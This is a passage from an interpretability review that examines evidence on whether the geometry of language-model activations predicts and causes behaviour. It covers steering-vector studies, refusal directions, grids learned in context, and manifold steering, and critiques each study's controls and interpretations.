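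The correlation of 0.76 also needs careful interpretation. Bhattarai and Alhanai counted each combination of dataset and layer as one observation, giving about 1,200 for Llama 3.1 8B. They report a correlation of 0.69 for that model, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.74. But the observations come from only 38 datasets, and neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the observations aren't independent. If only the datasets were counted as independent, the interval would widen to about 0.48 to 0.83. The correlation would still be clearly positive, but the estimate would be much less precise.

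Mixing datasets and layers also combines the question of whether some behaviours are easier to steer than others because they are better separated with the question of whether a given behaviour is easier to steer in the layers where it is better separated. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested each question individually, and found a correlation of 0.74 both after removing average differences between layers and after removing average differences between datasets. SNR therefore seems useful both for predicting which behaviours will respond to steering and for choosing a layer.

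### Does better separation make steering work?

None of these correlations shows that geometry causes the difference. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that a low SNR makes the estimated steering vector less accurate. In artificial activations with a known true direction, they found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the SNR and how closely the difference-of-means vector matched that direction. The mechanism is plausible, but they assumed that a single true direction existed. They also varied the gap between the two groups, and a wider gap should increase both the SNR and the accuracy of the vector.

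Braun's comparison of prompts is the closest thing to an experiment on real activations. Braun computed each steering vector in seven ways, for example by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, or by adding five worked examples. With instructions or examples, the individual differences agreed more closely, and with some of these prompts ten pairs were enough to give a nearly stable vector for most behaviours. Directional agreement predicts which behaviours respond to steering, but raising it by changing the prompts did not produce vectors that steered better.

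This is probably because an instruction adds much the same difference to every pair, which raises the average cosine without making the vector match the behaviour better. Replicators should therefore compare agreement across behaviours only when all the vectors come from the same kind of prompt.

Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from only 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples varied so much that the team could not distinguish the effects of different prompts. Behaviours that are hard to steer need more examples before their vectors stabilise, so a small replication is most likely to get poor vectors for these behaviours. More data won't help if a behaviour has no consistent direction. Braun suspects that the least steerable behaviours have none, which is one reason for steering along curves instead of straight lines.

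### Does steering one behaviour change another?

If geometry describes how behaviours relate inside a model, the angle between two behaviours' directions should predict how steering one affects the other. Raj tested this in *How Far Can You Steer?* in November 2026, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal, short-sightedness and making things up.

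Raj added one behaviour's vector to the model's activations and measured the change in the probability of the answer that matches another behaviour. Every vector was scaled to 20% of the typical activation length in that layer, so the steering strength was the same for every behaviour. Seven behaviours give 42 ordered pairs, which Raj tested at seven depths in four models, for a total of 1,176 measurements.

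The cosine between two directions had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of one behaviour's vector on the other behaviour. Raj tested this correlation by reassigning the behaviours' labels in all 5,040 possible ways, using the same reassignment in every model and layer. The p-value was 1 in 5,040, so no other assignment matched the correlation from the real one. This test is much stricter than one that treats the 1,176 measurements as independent.

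The relationship is real but weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation in ranks. Knowing that two directions are close helps a little in predicting whether steering one behaviour will raise or lower another, but not in predicting the size of the change. When Raj ignored the signs, the correlation between the size of the cosine and the size of the effect was 0.042, which is not significant.

A much better prediction was unlikely for two reasons. First, the cosine between flattery and refusal is the same in either order, but steering towards flattery may change refusal more than steering towards refusal changes flattery. Second, the effects were small. At six of the seven depths, the average change in probability was between 0.006 and 0.016, so noise could hide a relationship with the size of the effects. At the remaining depth, about 42% of the way through the network, the average change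 was 0.036.

### Eleven directions for refusal

Refusal is a good test of what the angles between directions mean, because researchers first described it with one direction and later found many. Arditi and colleagues (2024) argued that a single direction in the residual stream controls whether a model declines a request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work that complicated this account. Zhang and Sun (2025) found separate directions for recognising harm and for declining, and Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several independent directions that can each affect refusal.

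Joad and colleagues computed directions for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some kinds concerned harmful requests, while others concerned requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or harmless but refused anyway. The directions for hate speech and for help with crime had a cosine of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for needless refusals were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.06.

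Yet adding any of the eleven directions had a similar effect on how often the model declined. On a test set where Gemma normally declined half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, it declined at least 98% of the harmful requests and at least 88% of the harmless ones with any of the directions added. The directions differed more in the wording they produced. The one for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion, while others led to statements about safety or the model's lack of human experience.

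For example, suppose later layers use only the first coordinate of the activation to determine whether the model declines. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but adding either one raises the first coordinate by 1. The second coordinate might affect only the wording. Using sparse dictionaries, Joad and colleagues found evidence of such a shared part. They listed the 1,000 features most associated with each of eleven kinds of refusal, and 421 to 591 features, depending on the layer, were on every list.

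The effects may differ more than they appear to from these numbers. When every direction pushes a model close to 100%, differences between directions are hard to see. In Llama, where some effects were further from the limit, the rate for harmful requests ranged from 65% to 100%. Differences also appeared in Gemma when directions were removed. Removing those derived from harmful requests left few or no refusals, while removing those derived from incomplete, unsupported and similar requests left refusal rates between 34% and 45%. A better test would compare the directions at strengths where each has about half of its maximum effect.

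The results therefore revise the single-direction account but don't make it useless. Many directions can act on a common mechanism, and a researcher who studies only one kind of refusal may find one direction and mistake it for the whole mechanism. Similarly, Braun and colleagues' seven kinds of prompt gave vectors for the same behaviour with cosines as low as 0.07, yet these vectors steered about equally well on average. A replicator may therefore have replicated a result even if the direction they find is at a large angle to the original.

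### When other directions work just as well

The opposite problem arises when a direction for one thing also produces another. A steering effect is specific if vectors of the same length in other directions don't produce it. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this with simple language tasks in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They gave a model ten worked examples of a task, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed what to do. They then added a vector built from the outputs of attention heads that help with the task, and measured how far it restored the model's preference for the right answer.

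In the reference condition, Shih and colleagues copied the activations from a correct prompt into the chosen layer and every later one. A score of 1 means the vector had as large an effect as this copying, and 0 means it had no effect.

In Llama, the vector for translating English into Spanish scored 0.824. Four other directions of equal length scored between −0.316 and 0.085, so the effect was specific. In Qwen, the vector for changing verbs from the present to the past tense scored 0.544, but three of the four comparison directions scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665. The fourth, a random direction, scored 0.175. With only the random direction as a control, Qwen's vector would have appeared specific to its task.

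Two of those three directions came from the difference between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, so it would not be surprising if they helped. The third was the vector for a different task. Its success is a problem because it shows that Qwen's response did not depend on the vector being for the right task.

This does not establish a general difference between Qwen and Llama. Shih and colleagues tested each model on a different task and at only one layer, so the task or the layer could be responsible. Testing both tasks in both models would show which one is.

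The length of the vectors may also matter. In Qwen they were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations for correct and shuffled prompts, and in Llama they were 26 times as long. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to the length of that difference, the scores fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. Copying the model's own activation from the correct prompt into that one layer also had almost no effect, so successful steering did not work by recreating the state the model normally reaches there.

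Shih and colleagues got better evidence of use from another experiment. They trained a Qwen model to track a state through a series of moves and write down each step. They then edited the activation at a written state, leaving the text unchanged. In the two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit simply favoured one answer.

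Raj's results are more encouraging about specificity. With each vector's strength chosen in advance, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average on new questions. Three kinds of control vector had almost no effect: random vectors of equal length, vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels of matching and opposite answers, and random vectors scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. But none of these controls was a vector for another behaviour, the kind of control that exposed the problem in Qwen. Raj did measure how one behaviour's vector affects another and found mostly small effects, though those measurements used different strengths and layers.

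### The behavioural measure matters too

A weak correlation between geometry and behaviour can also come from how researchers measure the behaviour. Schiekiera and colleagues tested this without steering. They tried to reconstruct the similarities between eight models' internal representations of 5,000 nouns, using only the models' answers.

In the forced-choice task, a model was given a noun and 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. In the free-association task, it was given only the noun and wrote five associated words. Both tasks produced about the same number of responses per noun (626 and 630 before exclusions). Schiekiera and colleagues treated two nouns as similar if they drew similar responses, and used RSA to compare these similarities with those between the nouns' activations.

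The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. The models and their activations were the same, so the gap comes entirely from the behavioural task. For each noun, forced choice makes the model consider every other noun once. In free association, the model can write any word, and most pairs of nouns share few or no responses, so the responses give little information about how similar the nouns are.

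The gap between forced choice and free association also depends on which part of the geometry is compared. For each noun's five nearest neighbours, the overlap between behaviour and activations was 20% for forced choice and 18% for free association. Free association is therefore almost as good for identifying a noun's nearest neighbours, but much less informative about the rest of the space.

Even forced choice reveals little that is specific to one model. A model's geometry correlated at 0.74 with the average geometry of the other seven models. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted similarities between new nouns from this average and from two older language models, adding forced-choice answers raised the explained variance by only 2.2 percentage points, and adding free association raised it by 0.2. The study is also correlational, so it doesn't show that the models use these similarities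 to answer.

The effect of steering can also be measured in different ways. Braun and colleagues and Bhattarai and Alhanai measured preferences between two fixed answers, while Bas and Novak scored written text. Raj used both measures and found that they don't always agree. After choosing the steering strengths using two-answer questions, Raj had a language model score written answers from 0 to 4. For flattery, the average score was 1.35 when steering against it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when steering towards it. For making things up, the average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 when steering in either direction, so steering against the behaviour slightly increased it.

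The correlation of 0.76 therefore applies only to choices between two answers. To test whether it also holds for text the model writes, a replicator could compute the signal-to-noise ratio for Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours, scale all the steering vectors to the same length, and score how much each answer changes from the unsteered one.

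## Intervening on a geometry everyone can reproduce: grids learned in context

Steering studies often disagree because they measure different things. Researchers studying grids learned in context agree on the measurements but interpret them differently. They have found the same kind of pattern in the activations of about a dozen open models, but they don't know whether the models use it.

### Words on a hidden grid

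Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk over the grid, moving to a horizontal or vertical neighbour at each step, and gave a language model the words in the order visited. The list didn't describe the grid, but any two consecutive words in it were neighbours on the grid.

Accuracy is the total probability that the model gives to valid next words. If the walk is at "apple", whose neighbours are "bird" and "house", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, its accuracy at that step is 0.8. Accuracy rose as the walk got longer.

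Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and ran PCA on the 16 averages. In layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B, the plot looked more and more like the grid as the walk grew from 200 to 1,400 words. They found similar results with rings and hexagonal grids, and in four other Llama and Gemma models.

They measured the match with Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

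E = Σ A(i, j) × ‖h(i) − h(j)‖².

Here h(i) is the average activation for word i, and A(i, j) is 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs. Low energy means that neighbouring words have similar activations. Shrinking all distances between activations would also lower the energy, so later studies divide it by the same sum over all pairs.

In every model and graph that Park and colleagues tested, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. They concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make valid predictions. The timing is weak evidence that the model uses the structure, because the grid could be an early side effect of a process that improves accuracy without using the grid.

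They also argued against a simpler explanation, that the model copies pairs of words it has already seen. By their formula, on a grid of 25 words, a model that copies perfectly after one sighting would reach an accuracy of 1 − (24/25)⁵⁰ = 0.87 after only 50 words. Llama improved slowly at first and then faster, which did not fit the formula.

### Copying with two kinds of attention head

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced the grid in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words, but explained the result by copying. This explanation relies on previous-token heads and induction heads, which the studies of retrained Pythia models also examined. If the walk contains "apple bird" and later returns to "apple", these heads can copy "bird" as the prediction for the next word.

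1. At "bird", a previous-token head attends to the word before it and adds information about "apple" to the vector for "bird".
2. At the second "apple", an induction head searches for tokens whose vectors contain the information that "apple" came before them, and finds "bird".
3. The induction head copies information about "bird" into the current vector, which raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

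Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so copying gives a valid answer even if the model has not learned the grid. If "house" has also followed "apple", the head can attend to both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that these two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a small two-layer model, but the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

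To find induction heads, Arditi gave the model 32 random tokens and then repeated them in the same order. At each repeated token, an induction head attends to the token 31 places back, which followed the repeated token's first occurrence. Arditi scored previous-token heads as Trott did, ranked all 1,024 heads on each measure and set the outputs of the top ones to zero.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
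|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Removing the induction heads more than halved accuracy but left the grid in place, so the grid is not enough for good predictions. It may still be necessary; ruling that out would require a case where the grid disappears but accuracy stays high. Removing the previous-token heads destroyed both the grid and the model's accuracy. This could be because the model uses the grid to make predictions, or because the grid and the predictions depend separately on those heads. Arditi judged by eye from plots whether the grid had survived, so a partial loss could have gone unnoticed.

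Copying can be gradual, which weakens the argument that Llama learned too slowly to be copying. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) finds that some small trained models make predictions as if every possible continuation had already appeared a few times. Suppose these imaginary appearances add up to 10. After one real appearance of a valid next word, the model gives valid words a probability of 1/11, or 9%. After ten it gives them 50%, and after ninety, 90%. In a walk of 1,400 words over 16 places, each word appears about 88 times, so a model that copies this way could keep improving slowly throughout the walk.

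### A grid from mixing alone

Copying explains the accuracy but not the grid, which Arditi attributes to previous-token heads mixing each word's activation with that of a neighbour. Suppose "apple", "bird", "sand" and "milk" stand in that order around a square, so that "apple" is next to "bird" and "milk" and opposite "sand". Their original vectors are at right angles to one another.

When "apple" follows "bird", the head adds the vector for "bird" and the result is (1, 1, 0, 0). When "apple" follows "milk", the result is (1, 0, 0, 1). If each happens half the time, the average for "apple" is (1, ½, 0, ½), which is its own vector plus half of each neighbour's.

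| Word | Original vector | Average after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, ½, 0, ½) |
| bird | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, 1, ½, 0) |
| sand | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, ½, 1, ½) |
| milk | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (½, 0, ½, 1) |

Each new vector has a squared length of 1.5. The cosines, all previously 0, are now (½ + ½)/1.5 = 0.67 between "apple" and "bird" and (¼ + ¼)/1.5 = 0.33 between "apple" and "sand". The distances are now 1 between neighbours and 1.41 between opposite corners, so the four points form a flat square. The neighbours' share of the total squared distance falls from 0.67 to 0.50, so the normalised Dirichlet energy falls too. This map appears without any computation of position, and later layers need not use it.

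Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and one round of mixing produced a clear four-by-four grid. The activations in Llama also show signs of mixing. For example, when "math" followed "plane", its activation tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math".

The argument depends on where the heads write the copied information, and Arditi points out that real heads transform what they copy. In the square, if the heads wrote information about the previous word into separate directions, "apple" and "bird" would have a cosine of 0, because they have no neighbours in common. "Apple" and "sand" share both neighbours, so their cosine would still be 0.33. Opposite corners would then be closer than neighbours, and the representations would no longer form a square. Mixing can produce the grid, but Arditi has not shown that Llama's heads write in the way this requires.

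### When the task changes

If the grid is only a by-product of copying, a model may be unable to use it for anything else. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation usable in a given context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert if researchers can detect it but the response does not depend on it. The same grid could be usable for continuing a walk but inert for answering a question about it.

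They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 13B on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. The models generally formed the expected geometry, although in OLMo the pattern for the 16-word line formed early and later collapsed.

In the first test, the walk appeared either in the model's own reply, which the model continued, or in the user's message, in which case a few formatting tokens and an answer label separated the walk from the prediction. The models reliably gave a valid next word when continuing their own reply. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message, even though the geometry was equally good, and walks of 1,500 words did not help.

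Copying would lead to this failure, because an induction head looks for what followed the current token earlier in the context, and after the delay the current token is a label that never appeared in the walk. But a model that used the grid as a map would also need to retain the last word of the walk. The model might therefore fail because it lost that word, even if it does use the grid.

In the second test, the walk was followed by examples that matched each word with the word two places below it on the grid, and the model had to apply this rule to another word. The walk never jumps two places, so the model can't find the answer by copying pairs from it. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40% of the time.

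Even the 40% accuracy may depend little on the grid. Only eight words have another word two places below them, and the prompt showed six of these pairs, which use 12 of the 16 words. A model that avoided those 12 words and the one in the question would have three left, and would be right a third of the time by guessing. For a rule that moved one place down, a model that picked any neighbour seen in the walk would also score 33%.

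As a control, Lepori and colleagues listed every word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid. Difficulty in learning the rule therefore explains only part of the failure.

They also found that the grid was less clear in the activations for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk. The models may have failed because the grid had faded by the time they had to use it. Neighbour mixing would cause this fading, because the token before a word in the examples is usually not its neighbour on the grid.

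Four reasoning models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt listed the coordinates, both Gemini models scored almost perfectly. When Lepori and colleagues asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, they often mentioned a grid of the right size. Outsiders can't inspect these models' activations, so it is unclear whether they formed an internal grid and failed to use it or never formed one. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

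### Making the grid usable

A different prompt can turn some of these failures into successes. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) added worked demonstrations before the question. Each demonstration had its own walk, with the fruit names arranged differently, followed by examples of the two-step rule. The demonstrations improved the predictions of nine models. In the three Qwen3 models the team studied most closely, accuracy rose on all five graph shapes.

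A probe identified neighbouring fruits equally well with and without demonstrations, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed. But the information lay in different directions in the two cases, and a probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. Removing the probe's subspace also did more damage, relative to removing a random subspace, when the prompt contained demonstrations. So two prompts can produce equally clear geometry even though the model relies on it more in one of them.

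Matsutani and colleagues acknowledge that a random subspace doesn't control for removing other information the task requires. Still, their probe had to work for many arrangements of the fruits, so it couldn't memorise where each fruit was. *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* reports that, in other tasks, ablating a subspace formed in context reduces performance, and restoring it after corrupting the input recovers performance.

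### Removing the grid instead of the heads

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tried to reconcile Park and Arditi by removing the grid from Llama 3.1 8B. Ransome ran ten walks with the same words in the same grid positions and took the first two principal components from each. Three directions accounted for 93.3% of the variation among these 20 components. Ransome then removed the subspace spanned by those directions while the model read ten walks of 1,500 words.

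| What Ransome removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% |
| A random three-dimensional subspace | 89.7% |
| The grid subspace | 69.5% |
| 32 attention heads | 28% |
| The same heads and the grid subspace | 20% |

Ransome concludes that the grid is a significant part of how the heads improve predictions, but not the only part. The loss from removing the grid adds to the loss from removing heads, both with the 32 heads in the table and in a test with only two. The final 20% is probably no better than guessing. Ransome puts chance at 18.8% by treating all the words equally, but a random walk visits words with more neighbours more often, which raises chance to 19.8%.

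In Arditi's study, the grid survived the removal of induction heads and disappeared only without the previous-token heads. Ransome mistakenly writes that removing induction heads had destroyed it. Ransome calls the heads removed in the new experiment "copy heads", but they were probably previous-token heads, because Ransome's 28% is close to Arditi's result for those.

This is one person's study of one model, and all ten walks in the ablation used a single arrangement of words.

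The ablation shows that Llama needs something in the grid subspace to predict well. It doesn't show that the model needs the words' positions, because the same directions also help to tell the words apart. In the four-word example, the square lies along two directions, "apple" minus "sand" and "bird" minus "milk". Removing both turns all four averages into (½, ½, ½, ½), which erases the map but also makes the words indistinguishable. The ablation would therefore damage even a model that only copies, because an induction head could no longer find the right word.

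The damage is less complete with 16 words. Their averages vary in up to 15 dimensions, and Ransome removed three. The random subspace barely overlaps with those 15, so it is a weak control. A better control would remove three other directions from within the 15 dimensions, scaled to change the activations by the same amount. If accuracy then also fell to about 70%, the grid would have no special role.

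Park and colleagues had already tried a more specific intervention. They replaced the last word's coordinates on the first principal components with those of another word, and checked whether the model's top prediction became a neighbour of the other word. On the grid, this worked 57% of the time with two components and 68% with three, compared with 16% for a random vector. They describe the method as rudimentary and the effect as partial.

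Unlike an ablation, this intervention can change the answer in a predictable way, but it has the same ambiguity. Moving "apple" to the position of "sand" in the four-word square makes its vector identical to the one for "sand". An induction head would then look up what had followed "sand" and predict a neighbour of "sand".

Copying seems to be the main way Llama continues a walk. The head ablations support this directly, and copying explains why a short delay causes so much trouble. But calling the grid a "by-product" is misleading if it suggests that the model could lose the grid's directions without harm. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word, which induction heads need, and averaging that information over many steps can produce a grid. The model may therefore use this information at every step without ever using the grid as a map.

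### Why the grid appears late

Arditi points out a problem with the mixing explanation. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid becomes clear only after many words. Better averaging is unlikely to explain the delay, since Park and colleagues averaged over only the latest 50 tokens, in which each of the 16 words appears about three times whether the walk has 200 words or 1,400. A single round of mixing with the previous word should therefore give an equally clear grid at both lengths.

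Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a fuller explanation. In their theory, some of each word's attention goes to all the earlier occurrences of its neighbours, not only to the preceding token. The average over these occurrences becomes more reliable as the walk gets longer. The bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square root of the position in the text, so a walk four times as long halves the bound.

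Each layer then mixes the averages again. In the four-word square, mixing leaves the contrasts between opposite corners unchanged and removes the contrast between the pair "apple" and "sand" and the pair "bird" and "milk". In a larger grid, repeated mixing weakens patterns that change sharply between neighbours relative to patterns that change gradually. The most gradual patterns are the grid's coordinates, so they dominate the PCA plot.

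Park and colleagues had suggested that the model searches for the right structure by minimising Dirichlet energy. Yang, Tanaka and Hu instead treat the falling energy as a consequence of mixing. They found that energy in the gradual patterns rises through the layers of Llama while the total energy falls. Their proof assumes four kinds of attention pattern rather than deriving them, but those four account for more than 70% of the attention connections they measured.

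Induction heads are a plausible source of the wider mixing, because they attend to words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word, which are its neighbours in the grid. But the grid survived when Arditi removed the top 32 induction heads. Measuring the energy at several walk lengths with those heads removed would show whether they help sharpen the grid.

### How to separate the accounts

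A test needs cases where a map and a record of word pairs lead to different predictions. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, looked for such cases by giving Llama 3.1 8B walks on a grid and a ring that used the same 16 words. When the text contained equal amounts of both, PCA showed the grid and the ring in separate components. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend. But principal components are always at right angles, and the team did not run Arditi's mixing model on the combined walks.

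They also patched the activation at the last word of a grid walk into a ring walk that ended with the same word. At layer 30 of 32, this transferred 99% of the model's preference for grid neighbours over ring neighbours. The patched model also favoured grid neighbours that had never appeared next to that word in the ring walk, which Kowalyshyn and colleagues take as evidence against simple copying. But the model had already read 1,400 words of the grid walk when it produced the patched activation. It could have copied the answer from them, and by layer 30 the activation may already contain that answer. Steering with one vector for grid versus ring was much less effective for these unseen pairs. The team concludes that copying and a representation of the whole graph work together. This is plausible, but copying alone would produce much the same patching result.

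Leaving one link out of an ordinary walk would be an inconclusive test. A 1,400-step walk crosses each of the grid's 24 links about 58 times, so a model that learned the map well should infer that a link the walk never crosses doesn't exist.

A better design gives each place several words. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses such walks, and the model receives a randomly chosen word for each place, never the place itself. If each of 16 places has four words, the 24 links allow 768 ordered pairs of words, and about a quarter of these would never occur in a walk of 1,024 words. A model could predict the missing pairs if it represents places, but not if it only copies exact pairs.

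Having several words at each place also lets a researcher separate a word's position from its identity. They could average the activations for the words at each place, subtract one place's average from another's, and add the difference to the activation for a word left out of both averages. If the model used places, its predictions should move to the neighbours of the new place, including words that had never followed any of the words there. As a control, the researcher could add an equally large difference between two words at the same place, which should leave the predicted places unchanged.

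Repeating the intervention with the induction heads removed would show whether those heads read the position. They might, since induction heads can match similar contexts as well as identical ones, and then copying and the map would be parts of one mechanism. The experiment would need many arrangements of words in several models. Ransome found that the grid's directions changed almost completely when the same words moved to new places, so a result from one arrangement may not hold for another.

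## Steering along curved structures

Removing a grid from a model's activations also makes the words harder to tell apart, so the damage is hard to interpret. Researchers can instead keep the structure and move an activation along it. If the model's output depends on position within the structure, each position should give a predictable output. Such experiments are the best evidence so far that geometry affects behaviour.

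### Around the days of the week

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface. The work comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The researchers asked the model 49 questions, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", one for each combination of seven days and seven numbers.

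1. They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, averaged the activations for questions with the same answer, and fitted a closed curve through the seven averages.
2. They did the same for the outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The average outputs also form a loop, because the model gives most of its leftover probability to neighbouring days.
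3. They moved from one day's average activation to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step they put the new activation into the model and recorded the output.
4. They measured how far each output was from the nearest point on the output curve.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The point halfway along the curve from Monday to Thursday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.45 from each. The midpoint of the straight line is near the centre, at least 0.8 from every day. In Llama, steering along the curve moved the probability steadily from each day to the next, while steering along the straight line made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours.

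The distance between a steered output p and a natural output q is −log Σ√(pq), which is 0 when they are identical. The table gives the sum of this distance over 50 steps for this task and three similar ones. It also shows how well distances between activations, measured along the activation curve or in a straight line, correlate with distances along the output curve.

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Distance from natural outputs, curve | Distance from natural outputs, straight line |
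|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Following the curve keeps the outputs almost three times as close to natural ones as steering in a straight line does. For days, the absolute difference is smaller than this ratio suggests. If a natural output puts all its probability on Wednesday and a steered one puts only half there, the distance between them is 0.35. Three distances of that size would add up to more than the total for straight-line steering over all 50 steps, so most of the straight-line outputs must be close to natural.

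Straight-line steering replaced the whole activation, while manifold steering replaced 64 principal components and kept the rest. This should make no difference for days, because the activations for 49 questions vary in at most 48 dimensions, and 64 components cover all of that variation. It could make the comparison unfair for ages, which had 909 questions, but the ratio between the two methods is about the same there.

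### Running the test in reverse

The forward test shows that following the activation curve is enough to produce natural outputs, but quite different activations might do just as well. To check, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 points along the output curve and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce them. The search started from the straight line, and its objective did not include the activation curve.

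The resulting paths bent towards the curve anyway. On a scale where 1 means that a path lies exactly on the activation curve, they scored 0.77 for days, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages. The straight lines scored 0.42, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.24. The search could change only the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, which helped keep the paths near the curve.

### How much of the match is expected

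Some of this agreement would appear in almost any model. The fitted curve passes exactly through the average activations for the seven days, so steering from Monday to Thursday inserts the model's usual activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which unsurprisingly produce the usual outputs. A path of straight segments joining consecutive days would pass through the same averages. If it worked as well as the smooth curve, the order of the days would matter but the curvature between them would not.

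The choice of layer also makes the reverse test easier to pass. At the last layer, two activations that give the same output must have the same score-affecting part, apart from rescaling. Layer 28 is only four layers earlier, so an optimiser that reproduces the outputs probably has to recover part of the activation curve.

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to grids learned in context. Moving along one axis of a fitted surface changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged. The grid could still be a by-product of copying, because the activation at layer 28 may already contain the copied prediction.

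They also used a small video model that predicts how a car moves on a hill. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99, but much of this match was guaranteed because they calculated the "output" probabilities from the activation's distance to a set of reference activations. The predicted images are better evidence, because steering along the curve moved the car smoothly, while steering along the straight line blurred it.

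### Beliefs about a list of numbers

In an earlier Goodfire study, *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found that straight-line steering can change something the researcher meant to leave alone. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number matched that distribution well. When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations formed a curve.

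Sarfati and colleagues then steered from the average activation for 300 towards the one for 700. When straight-line steering had moved the mean to 500, the distribution was much too wide. Steering along the curve kept the standard deviation near 100.

The extra width isn't a mathematical necessity. The score for a number x in an ideal normal distribution with mean 300 is −(x − 300)²/20,000, plus a constant. Averaging this with the score for mean 700 gives

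−[(x − 500)² + 40,000] / 20,000.

The 40,000 is the same for every x, so it cancels when the model converts scores into probabilities. This leaves a normal distribution with the intended mean of 500 and standard deviation of 100. The widening must therefore come from differences between Llama's scores and these ideal ones, or from the normalisation applied before the scores are computed.

The model also produces wide distributions without steering. When the numbers in the prompt suddenly switched from around 300 to around 700, the mean of its output distribution adjusted quickly, but the distribution stayed too wide for about 300 tokens. A wide output that would be unnatural after a steady list is therefore normal after a sudden change, so whether a path counts as natural depends on which inputs the researchers used to fit the curve.

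In May 2026, an independent researcher repeated the study in the same model and replicated the curves, the response to a sudden change, and the advantage of steering along the curve. The researcher also replicated the negative result that adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation does not give the activations for other combinations of the two.

One measurement did not replicate. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes to recognise particular means, and reported that they could closely estimate the probe for an intermediate mean from the probes for other means. The replicator's estimates were much less accurate, even with the original code. The replicator also found that a reported drop in the probes' dimensionality at the last layer disappeared with a different optimiser, so the drop was at least partly an artefact of how the probes were trained.

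This replication supports the use claim in one model. Sarfati and colleagues found similar curves in several others, which extends only the geometry claim.

### Counting characters

All of these interventions change a model's answer directly, whereas Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, changed an intermediate quantity that the model needs to compute its answer. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to count the characters itself.

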